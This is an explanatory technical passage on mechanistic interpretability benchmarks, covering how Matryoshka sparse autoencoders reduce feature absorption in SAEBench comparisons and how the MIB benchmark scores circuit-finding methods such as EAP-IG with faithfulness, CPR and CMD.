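The Matryoshka SAE changes what the latents have to reconstruct. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named it after Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and several dictionaries of growing size share them. In the main experiment, the smallest dictionary consists of the first 2,048 latents. The next consists of the first 6,144, followed by 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without help from any latent outside it, and training minimises the sum of the five errors:

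$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b_D + \sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i d_i\Big) \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $m$ runs over the five dictionary sizes, $h_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. The last term, which TopK and BatchTopK SAEs also have, helps prevent dead latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so training pushes them towards concepts that are useful on many tokens. The last 34,816 contribute only to the full reconstruction, so they can specialise.

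This removes much of the incentive for feature absorption. Take the earlier example of the token "short", whose activation is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1. A small dictionary contains a latent for "starts with S", and the full dictionary adds a latent for "short". The SAE can represent the token in two ways:

| On the token "short" | Error of small dictionary | Error of full dictionary | Total error | Active latents |
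|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Short" latent absorbs "starts with S" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Both latents are active | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

An ordinary SAE has only the full dictionary, so training favours the option with fewer active latents. In the Matryoshka SAE, absorption leaves the small dictionary with nothing to represent "short", which doubles the total error. Avoiding absorption requires one more active latent, which the SAE could have used to represent another part of the activation. The nesting does not protect against absorption between two latents that both belong to the smallest dictionary.

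Bussmann and colleagues saw the same difference in a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that still activated on "Lily".

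The Matryoshka SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B used the BatchTopK rule to choose the active latents, so a BatchTopK SAE is equivalent to a Matryoshka SAE with one dictionary. Comparing the two therefore isolates the effect of nesting. Using three dictionaries instead of five improved loss recovered but worsened absorption and spurious correlation removal (SCR). Using ten reduced absorption slightly further but made loss recovered and automated interpretability considerably worse. Training with five dictionaries took about 50% longer than training a standard SAE.

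### How the SAEs were trained

Karvonen and colleagues trained every design with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. For each design, number of latents and model, they targeted six values of L0, from 20 to 640. This gives 252 combinations, which they describe as "over 200 SAEs". They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, in the same order.

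Designs with a sparsity penalty can't hit a chosen L0 exactly, so a fair comparison uses curves across L0 values rather than single SAEs with the same target. The actual L0 values ranged from about 20 to 1,000, a much wider range than the 20 to 200 covered by most earlier work.

Karvonen and colleagues trained larger and smaller dictionaries on the same amount of data, so a 65,000-latent SAE took about 16 times as much computation to train as a 4,000-latent one. When they tested 16,000-latent TopK and ReLU SAEs at several points in training, most of the improvement on many metrics had come by 50 million tokens. They caution that larger dictionaries may benefit from longer training.

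### Rankings on reconstruction and on concepts

With 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and an L0 below 100, the designs ranked clearly on loss recovered, with BatchTopK first, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of the gaps nearly closed, and only P-annealing and ReLU were still behind.

Karvonen and colleagues report that, at an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). They put Matryoshka's lead over the other designs at 30–40% on absorption and SCR. A researcher who had only the preceding ranking would probably not choose this design. On its own results page, the SAEBench team rates Matryoshka only "near best" on sparse probing, so the count of five is slightly generous.

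At an L0 of 40 in the Matryoshka paper, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs, but explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% compared with 72%). The loss in reconstruction may matter less than it seems, since at higher L0 the language model predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction. These figures are not an independent replication, because Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench's tests and baseline SAEs, and two of the paper's four authors, Karvonen and Nanda, also worked on SAEBench.

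Karvonen and colleagues found the other designs (TopK, BatchTopK, P-annealing, Gated and JumpReLU) "often difficult to differentiate" on SAEBench's metrics, even though their inventors had shown differences in reconstruction. Where the designs do differ, their ranking can depend on the metric. For example, P-annealing consistently did better than Gated on absorption but worse on loss recovered. A design's position on the reconstruction curve is therefore a poor predictor of its other scores.

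ReLU came last on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, so the newer designs do improve on the original. The absorption result warrants some caution, though, because it reverses what the team announced in December 2024. In the beta release, ReLU SAEs showed less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and the team concluded that the field had made absorption worse by pursuing better reconstruction. After the team retrained the ReLU SAEs with Anthropic's newer recipe, ReLU had the most absorption. They think the early SAEs had looked good because so many of their latents were dead. This is plausible, since an SAE with many dead latents is effectively smaller, and smaller SAEs absorb less. The reversal also means that a comparison of designs can depend on how well each one was trained.

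### Larger dictionaries

Increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability in every design. It also worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. With the number of ablated latents held fixed, SCR scores fell in most designs but generally rose in Matryoshka SAEs.

This complicates an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents and reported that their measures of latent quality generally improved with size. Those measures included how well the best single latent predicts each of 61 labelled concepts, and whether simple text patterns explain when a latent is active. Gao and colleagues didn't try to remove a concept by ablating a group of latents, or measure absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described a few months later.

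Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting explains the decline. A small SAE may have one latent for punctuation marks, while a large one has separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks but none for punctuation as a whole. Each of these may be easy to interpret, which would explain why automated interpretability improves. But to remove a concept, a researcher now has to find all of its latents, and ablating 20 may no longer be enough. A Matryoshka SAE still needs general latents for its small dictionaries, even as it adds specific ones.

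Some evidence supports this. In the first-letter task at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK SAEs used three latents per letter on average, while Matryoshka SAEs used one. They also cite work by Leask and colleagues, who doubled the size of an SAE and found that only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same concepts as the smaller SAE's latents, but more sparsely.

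The SCR result might simply reflect a smaller change to the larger SAE, since 20 latents are about 0.12% of a 16,000-latent SAE but only 0.03% of a 65,000-latent one. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues compared the two sizes while ablating six different numbers of latents, from 5 to 500. They report that designs without nested dictionaries still did worse at the larger size. ReLU is an exception, since its SCR scores improved with size too, although they were the lowest of any design.

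The check makes the simpler explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because any given number of ablated latents is a four times smaller share of the larger SAE. In the beta results, each TopK SAE could use whichever number of ablated latents, up to 500, gave it the best score, and the larger SAEs still had no clear advantage. This suggests that extra latents don't help to isolate a concept, but it is weaker evidence that they do harm.

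Karvonen and colleagues also tested the Gemma Scope SAEs on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. These SAEs use the JumpReLU design and have up to a million latents. Again, loss recovered and automated interpretability improved with size, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. The pattern holds in a bigger language model and in SAEs that another team trained. Because Gemma Scope has only one design at these sizes, these results can't show whether Matryoshka SAEs would keep their advantage at a million latents.

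The layer also made a large difference. Sparse probing scores were higher in later layers, while unlearning worked best in earlier ones. In the last layer tested in each model, the unlearning score was close to zero for every dictionary size, so an SAE that does badly at unlearning may just have been trained on the wrong layer.

### Different tasks, different sparsity

The best L0 depends on the task:

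- Automated interpretability is often better at low L0.
- Sparse probing and SCR often do best at moderate L0.
- Loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL and TPP improve as L0 rises.

SAEs scored best on RAVEL and TPP at an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues had not expected this, especially as SCR, which closely resembles TPP, shows no such pattern. They guess that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each latent. If red things and triangles both occur often, for instance, one latent for "red triangle" keeps L0 lower than separate latents for the colour and the shape, but nobody can then change the colour alone. This could explain the RAVEL and TPP results, but not why TPP and SCR differ. Chanin later repeated the tests and found that TPP is also a noisy metric.

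Matryoshka SAEs lead within the usual range of L0, but above 200 they are often no better than the other designs. On sparse probing with a single latent, the best scores came from 65,000-latent ReLU SAEs with an L0 over 200. That result is weak evidence for ReLU, because sparse probing scores fall within a narrow range whatever the design, size or sparsity, and Gao and colleagues had already called their own probing metric "quite noisy". But it does show that ReLU, the oldest design, is not worst at everything, and ReLU SAEs also did about as well as the others on unlearning.

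Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. A lower L0 might suit someone who mainly wants to interpret latents, while a higher one might suit someone who wants to edit facts, as in RAVEL, and can accept latents that are harder to interpret.

### Smaller models and artificial data

On Pythia-160M, the designs ranked much as they did on Gemma-2-2B for reconstruction, but Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared. Sparse probing, absorption and TPP also showed different patterns. The SAEBench team suggests that these tests assume the language model represents things like spelling and professions well, which a model this small may not. If so, the SAE can't separate those concepts because they aren't clear in the activations.

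That is plausible, and Karvonen and colleagues based their main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B, so the ranking rests on one layer of one language model. The differences between designs were clearest in SAEs with 65,000 latents, and the team warns that they may shrink or vanish in smaller ones. Bussmann and colleagues likewise found no advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on the chess model, where they matched the other designs at low L0 and did slightly worse above about 150. The chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is much less sparse there than in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304.

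Later researchers got conflicting results when they compared the designs on artificial activations. They built these by adding up features they had chosen, so they could check directly whether an SAE found the right ones. Like SAEBench, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite on the same artificial data, using training settings from its own experiments. On a scale where 1 means the SAE found every feature's exact direction, TopK SAEs with 100 active latents scored 0.825 and Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.375, the lowest of the four designs. Dead latents may be part of the reason, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame them for a drop in Matryoshka's results at low L0. How an SAE is trained could matter as much as its design, as with the early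 ReLU SAEs.

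## How does MIB score a method that finds circuits?

Most methods that find circuits score how important each component or connection in the model is for the task, then keep the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. MIB's circuit localization track uses these scores to build circuits of several sizes, then measures how closely each circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

### Tasks, models and test sets

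The track uses four open language models: GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). It scores a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, which leaves 11 combinations. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list them in a report on a workshop competition that used MIB:

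| Task | Example | Training examples | Examples per test set | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | 10,000 | 1,000 | All four |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 34,400 addition, 17,400 subtraction | 1,000 per operation | Llama |
| Colour questions | "A box is brown. What color is a box?" | 110 | 50 | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
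| ARC Easy | School science question | 2,251 | 1,188 | Gemma, Llama |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science question | 1,119 | 586 | Llama |

The colour questions and ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge) both have four options labelled A to D. A colour question contains its own answer, so it tests only whether the model can handle multiple-choice questions. ARC also requires some knowledge of science.

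Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them extensively, and the two question tasks because they had been studied less. On the familiar tasks, new circuits can be checked against earlier findings. But researchers developed many circuit-finding methods on IOI, so a method could do well there simply because its design suits that task. Testing it on the less familiar tasks makes this easier to notice.

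Researchers find circuits on the training examples, tune their methods on a validation set and test them on a public test set. For the leaderboard, they upload either the importance scores or nine finished circuits, containing at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model's connections. The organisers then evaluate the submission on a private test set, where the IOI sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test sets. The rules in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) allow two submissions a week, which limits how much an entrant could learn about the private set by trial and error.

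### How the counterfactual shapes the task

MIB tests a circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it with activations from a counterfactual input. This preserves any information that the original and counterfactual inputs share, so a circuit can omit the components that process that information with little effect on its score. The choice of counterfactual therefore partly defines the task.

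Suppose the right answer to a science question is option B, and the counterfactual has the same question and options but different option letters. The components that work out which option is right may do the same thing on both inputs. If so, the circuit only needs to include the components that turn the chosen option into a letter. If the counterfactual were a different science question, the circuit would also need the components that supply the scientific knowledge.

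*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that MIB's counterfactuals change the symbols for ARC and the numbers for subtraction. An ARC circuit in MIB may therefore tell us more about how a model picks a letter than about how it recalls science. A discussion of *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* makes the general point that "the ablation determines the task." MIB fixes the counterfactuals, so all methods are at least looking for a circuit for the same task.

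### The faithfulness formula

MIB measures behaviour with the logit difference, here the model's raw score for the right answer to the original input minus its raw score for the right answer to the counterfactual. It averages this over the test examples and calls the result $m$. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is then

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(N)$ is the result for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the result for an empty circuit, where the whole model has counterfactual activations. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it matches the empty circuit.

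Suppose the sentence about Mary and John has a counterfactual whose right answer is "John", and the full model favors "Mary" by 3. The empty circuit behaves as if it had been given the counterfactual, so it might favor "John" by 3, which makes $m(\varnothing)$ equal to −3. A circuit that favors "Mary" by 1.5 then has a faithfulness of (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3), or 0.75. A circuit that favors neither name scores 0.5, so a faithfulness of 0.5 here means the circuit can't do the task at all. A circuit that favors "Mary" by 4.2, more than the full model does, scores 1.2.

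This test shows whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but not whether it is necessary. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a reverse test, which patches the circuit itself and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. The paper also checks how much this patching harms the model's performance on other tasks, since patching a circuit made of general-purpose components would harm many of them.

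### One curve, two scores

MIB measures faithfulness at the nine circuit sizes listed above and at 100%, and plots the ten values as a curve. A circuit usually becomes more faithful as it grows, and one that contains the whole model is perfectly faithful by definition. If researchers could choose the size, they could raise their scores by submitting larger circuits. A single fixed size would favour whichever method happened to do best there.

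It then computes two scores from the curve, one for each of the goals that Mueller and colleagues found mixed together in earlier uses of "faithfulness". The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), the area under the curve, rewards circuits that do the task well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), the area between the curve and 1, is lower for circuits that behave like the model, failures included:

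$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\,dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model's connections. A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. Only ten points on the curve are known, so the calculation joins them with straight lines, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes.

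The two scores can also come from different circuits. A component that pushes the model away from the right answer can have a negative importance score. For CPR, such harmful components belong at the bottom of the ranking. For CMD, MIB ignores the sign and ranks components by the size of their effect, so a strongly harmful component goes near the top. This suits CMD, which is meant to capture the model's failures too, but a method gets no credit in CMD for telling helpful components from harmful ones.

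### Measuring the size of a circuit

Some methods select nodes, which are whole components such as attention heads. Others select edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. Still others select single dimensions of a component's output, which MIB calls neurons. To put all of these on one scale, MIB converts every circuit into a weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

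The sum runs over the circuit's edges, each from a component $u$ to a component $v$. $N_u$ is the set of neurons in $u$ and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit, so each edge is weighted by the fraction of $u$'s neurons that the circuit keeps. If a circuit includes a whole node, it includes all of that node's outgoing edges at full weight. If it keeps only 192 of the node's 768 neurons, each of those edges counts as a quarter of an edge. MIB divides the total by the number of edges in the full model to get a percentage.

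Under this rule, a node in an early layer adds many edges to a circuit. Each head in GPT-2 small has three separate inputs, and its output can reach every head in the later layers. A head in the first of the 12 layers can therefore feed 11 × 12 × 3 = 396 inputs of later heads. It also feeds 12 MLPs (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) and the model's final output, for a total of 409 edges. A head in the last layer has only two outgoing edges. Counted this way, the whole model has 32,491 edges, so a circuit with 0.1% of them has about 32 edges and cannot include even one complete head from the first layer.

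An edge-based method could keep only the three or four connections of that head that matter. This gives edge-based methods an advantage at small circuit sizes, though arguably a fair one, since they locate the source of the behaviour more precisely.

### How much each circuit size counts

A useless method, whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model, has a CMD of about 0.75. Its faithfulness is 0 at the first nine sizes and 1 at the last. Between 0.1% and 50% of edges, the curve stays at 0, and the area between it and 1 adds 0.499 to CMD. Between 50% and 100%, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, and the triangle above it adds 0.25.

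This assumes a linear scale for size. On a logarithmic scale, where going from 1% to 10% counts as much as from 10% to 100%, the same method would average 0.95. The published results fit the linear scale. In the table by Arad and colleagues, a control that ranks edges at random has a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 for every combination of model and task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also describe the scale as linear, and criticise it for giving the range from 1% to 2% the same weight as 50% to 51%, where almost any ranking has already recovered the behaviour.

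Circuits with between 50% and 100% of the edges get half of the total weight. The next table shows the weight of each of the ten measurements and the faithfulness of circuits from two hypothetical methods.

| Share of edges | Weight | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 0.0075 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
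| 5% | 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **CPR** | | **0.97** | **1.48** |
| **CMD** | | **0.03** | **0.51** |

The six smallest circuits, with up to 5% of the edges, have a combined weight of 0.074, while the 50% circuit alone has a weight of 0.4. Suppose one method recovers the behaviour completely with 1% of the edges and another needs 10%. The first method's circuit is a tenth of the size, which most researchers would consider a much better result, but the two CMD scores differ by only about 0.07. A method's CMD score would worsen by about the same amount if its 50% circuit had a faithfulness of 1.17 instead of 1.

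Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a different summary, the circuit recognition score, which gives small circuits more weight by measuring the area on a logarithmic scale. They compare two faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model that isn't in MIB. One curve recovers the behaviour early, while the other does so later and then exceeds the full model. CPR and CMD both rank the later curve above the earlier one, and the circuit recognition score reverses that order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use their metric to argue for their own method, but their objection to the linear scale doesn't depend on the metric or the method.

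### Circuits that exaggerate

Methods A and B give the same results for circuits with up to 2% of the model's edges. As the circuits get larger, A's approach the full model's behaviour, while B's overshoot it. B's circuit with 10% of the edges has a faithfulness of 2. In the example with Mary and John, this circuit would score "Mary" 9 higher than "John", while the full model scores her 3 higher. B has a better CPR than A but a much worse CMD.

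Overshooting happens when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads lower the scores of names that appear earlier in the sentence. If a circuit keeps the heads that promote "Mary" and excludes those that suppress it, the circuit will prefer "Mary" more strongly than the model does. This is a success if the aim is to find the components that help with the task, but it misrepresents how the model behaves. Overshooting is common, and the highest CPR that Arad and colleagues report is 3.20.

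CMD treats overshooting and undershooting alike, as *Query Circuits* (2025) points out, so a faithfulness of 1.2 counts against a method as much as one of 0.8. A CMD near 0.5 could describe circuits that barely do the task, or circuits like B's, which do it too strongly. Readers need the CPR score or the curve itself to tell which.

### Averages and errors

Even a CMD of 0 wouldn't guarantee that the circuits behave like the model on every example, because faithfulness compares averages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one example and −1 on another, which it gets wrong, for an average of 1.5. A circuit with differences of 2 and 1 has the same average, and thus perfect faithfulness, but gets both examples right.

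Zhang and colleagues found that circuits often fail to reproduce the model's errors. The 26-head IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues described by hand has a faithfulness of 0.956 when average activations replace everything outside it, yet it reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors. Circuits from three automated methods matched the model on at least 97% of the sentences the model got right, but on no more than 42% of those it got wrong.

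The gap between right and wrong answers also appeared on MIB's tasks. Zhang and colleagues found Gemma-2's circuit for ARC Challenge using training questions, 38% of which the model gets wrong. With 1% of the edges, the circuit kept 80.3% of the model's right answers on the test questions and 54.4% of its wrong ones. This may be partly because models tend to favor their wrong answers by smaller margins, so a small disturbance can flip them. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equal margins, several of the ARC gaps shrank, but the gaps on IOI remained.

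CMD is meant to cover a model's failures, but MIB provides little evidence about them because it excludes combinations of model and task in which the model often fails. Zhang and colleagues left addition and the colour questions out of their experiments because the public test sets contained only seven and five model errors, respectively.

### A model with a known circuit

Mueller and colleagues also point out that nobody knows the best and worst achievable faithfulness scores. If the best method has a CMD of 0.04 on some task, it may have found the best possible circuits, or much better ones may exist. They therefore added a fifth model from InterpBench, a set of transformers trained to implement circuits chosen in advance. Because the correct edges are known, MIB can check directly whether a method finds them.

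The score for this model is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. Suppose a model has six edges, two of which belong to the true circuit, and a method ranks those two first and third. The true edge ranks higher in seven of the 2 × 4 = 8 possible pairs of a true edge and a false one, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5 on average, though MIB's random control happened to score 0.44.

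*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that an earlier tool, Tracr, also provides artificial transformers with known circuits, but Tracr compiles them from programs that people write. InterpBench models get their weights from training, which should make them more like ordinary language models. Their circuits may still be tidier than an ordinary model's, which no one designs. A high AUROC is good evidence that a method can find the kind of circuit researchers plant, but weaker evidence that it would find the circuits in Llama.

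## Which circuit-finding methods score best?

When Mueller and colleagues first ran MIB, the best method on average was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. In 2026, a method that learns its ranking of connections through training scored far higher than EAP-IG on CPR, which measures how well a circuit does the task, but its circuits greatly exaggerate the model's behaviour. On CMD, which measures how closely a circuit matches the full model's behaviour, most of the best published scores still come from EAP-IG and its close relatives.

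### Exact patching

Edge activation patching measures the effect of each edge directly. The researcher patches one edge at a time with its signal from the counterfactual input and records how far the logit difference falls. The score is positive if the edge helps the model reach the right answer and negative if it hinders it.

Exact patching runs the model once for each edge on each example. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so scoring them all on 1,000 examples would take more than 32 million runs. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that needed more than a week, and exact patching met that limit only on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, the two smallest models.

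### Estimates from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those runs with an estimate. A gradient is a slope, which here shows how much the logit difference would change if an activation changed slightly. One backward pass, the calculation that also drives ordinary training, gives the gradient at every component at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated effect is

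$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u,v) = (a_u - a'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}\bigg|_{x}$$

Here $a_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original input $x$, $a'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual, and $m$ is the logit difference. The last factor is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the input of $v$. If patching the edge would lower the signal from $u$ by 2 units and the gradient is 0.4, EAP estimates that the logit difference would fall by 0.8. EAP needs the same number of passes through the model regardless of how many edges the model has.

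EAP assumes that the slope at the original input holds all the way to the counterfactual. Suppose the logit difference rises by 1 for each unit of a signal until the signal reaches 3.5, then stays flat. The signal is 5 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual, so patching it lowers the logit difference by 3.5. But the slope at 5 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. Attention heads can behave like this, since a head that already attends almost entirely to one token hardly responds to a small change.

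EAP-IG averages the slope at several points between the two inputs. With five steps, the slopes at signals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.6, and multiplying by the distance of 5 gives an estimate of 3, much closer to 3.5. With enough steps, the estimate for a single signal would be exact, because the total change equals the average slope times the distance.

MIB includes two versions, both with five steps:

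- EAP-IG-inputs blends the two inputs' embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, and lets the model compute everything else from each blend. This takes about five passes.
- EAP-IG-activations blends the activations inside the model instead. It has to do so separately for each layer, which takes about 60 passes in GPT-2 small.

### Learned masks and information flow

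Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) uses training to learn the probability θ that each edge belongs to the circuit. At each training step, it keeps some edges' original signals, replaces others with counterfactual signals, and gives a few a random blend of the two. An edge with θ = 0.9 keeps its original signal 85.5% of the time, gets the counterfactual signal 5.5% of the time, and gets a blend the remaining 9%. Blending is most frequent at θ = 0.5, where it is least certain whether the edge belongs to the circuit.

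The training loss adds a penalty for large circuits to a measure of how far the output probabilities are from the full model's. Each edge's final probability is its score. Because UGS changes many edges at once, it can in principle learn how they work together. But it uses so much memory that the larger models did not fit on an 80 GB graphics card, even with one example at a time.

Information flow routes (IFR) scores an edge highly if the vector an earlier component wrote is close to the vector the later component receives. It uses no counterfactuals, gradients or interventions. If a component receives the vector (4, 2), the sum of (3, 1) from one source and (1, 1) from another, the two edges score 0.67 and 0.33. These scores show where most of the signal came from but not whether it matters for the task, and much of what passes through a model on the sentence about Mary and John is unrelated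 to the task.

IFR's scores add up to 1 at each receiving component, so they can't be ranked across the whole model. MIB builds IFR circuits with a greedy search, which starts at the model's output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that touches the circuit so far. For the other methods, it takes the edges with the highest scores.

### MIB's first results

This table shows CMD (lower is better) for seven of the 11 combinations of model and task. The last column shows AUROC (higher is better) on the InterpBench model, whose true circuit is known. NAP-IG is the version of attribution patching with integrated gradients that scores components instead of edges. A dash means Mueller and colleagues did not run the method.

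| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Colours, Qwen | ARC Easy, Llama | ARC Challenge, Llama | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.36 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
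| NAP-IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.20 | – | – | 0.74 |
| IFR | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs performs best on average on both CMD and CPR. Its lead on CMD is small, with an average of 0.068 over all 11 combinations against 0.075 for plain EAP. Without IOI in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.02 and EAP scored 0.15, EAP would be slightly ahead. EAP was also better on two of the three sets of multiple-choice questions in Llama and tied on the other.

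The stronger evidence for EAP-IG-inputs is its CPR, which was higher than EAP's on all 11 combinations and averaged 1.56 against 0.93. Most scores were similar on the private test set. The largest drop was on ARC Challenge, where EAP-IG-inputs' CPR fell from 0.98 to 0.31 and EAP's fell from 0.82 to 0.26, about what a random ranking gets.

The methods rank differently on the model with a known circuit. EAP-IG-activations came first, while EAP-IG-inputs, the overall winner, came behind UGS and all three versions of plain EAP, level with IFR. This is one small model trained to do one task, so the result is a weak reason to prefer another method, but it is the only test in this track that checks the edges themselves.

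UGS matched the gradient methods on IOI but scored below them on the colour questions. It was less competitive on CPR, unsurprisingly, because its training rewards matching the full model rather than beating it. IFR did better than random on most combinations but worse than random on three, including IOI in Llama.

### Why the exact method can lose

Exact patching had the lowest CMD in the table on IOI in GPT-2, but its CMD on the same task in Qwen-2.5 was 0.49, much worse than the methods that approximate it. On the InterpBench model it did worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons.

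One is that they ran it on fewer examples because it was so slow. An exact measurement on a few sentences can be a poor guide to the average over many, especially when ranking thousands of edges.

The other is that it patches one edge at a time, and an edge's effect on its own may not predict what happens when a circuit leaves out thousands of edges at once. For example, when Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the heads in GPT-2 small that normally copy the right name, they measured an effect of only 0.14, because backup heads took over. The backups had an effect of 0.74, so a ranking based on these figures would put them above the heads that normally do the copying. When the researchers held later components at their original values, so that nothing could compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

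But EAP also scores each edge separately, and it got 0.15 where exact patching got 0.49. Scoring edges one at a time therefore can't explain the gap by itself, and the small number of examples is the more likely cause. Another result from Vaidyanathan and colleagues supports this. They ranked attention heads instead of edges, which leaves few enough candidates to test each one on 100 to 200 pairs of prompts. Over 15 combinations of model and task, exact patching had an average faithfulness score of 0.59 on their scale, compared with 0.53 for EAP and 0.48 for EAP-IG. Exact patching seems to be a good method that needs too much compute to run properly in MIB's edge-level setting.

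### Ablation type and the unit of the circuit

MIB always tests circuits with counterfactual activations, but a method can use other replacement values to find the circuit. Mueller and colleagues tried EAP with counterfactual activations, average activations and "optimal" values, which are fixed vectors they trained to damage task performance as little as possible. On IOI in GPT-2, the CMD was 0.03 with counterfactuals, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimal values.

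Part of this advantage comes from the test. Searching with counterfactuals matches the way MIB scores circuits, while searching with averages also assigns importance to components that handle what the two inputs share. On the InterpBench model, where the score doesn't depend on any ablation, averages and optimal values did slightly better (0.78 and 0.77, against 0.73 for counterfactuals). Counterfactuals are the right choice for scoring well on MIB, but these results don't show that they find more accurate circuits.

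Scoring edges instead of components made a bigger difference. NAP-IG had a CMD of 0.27 on IOI in GPT-2, nine times that of EAP-IG-inputs. MIB counts all of a component's outgoing edges toward circuit size, so Mueller and colleagues let the component-based methods choose individual dimensions of a component's output. This made smaller circuits possible, but the edge-based methods still scored better.

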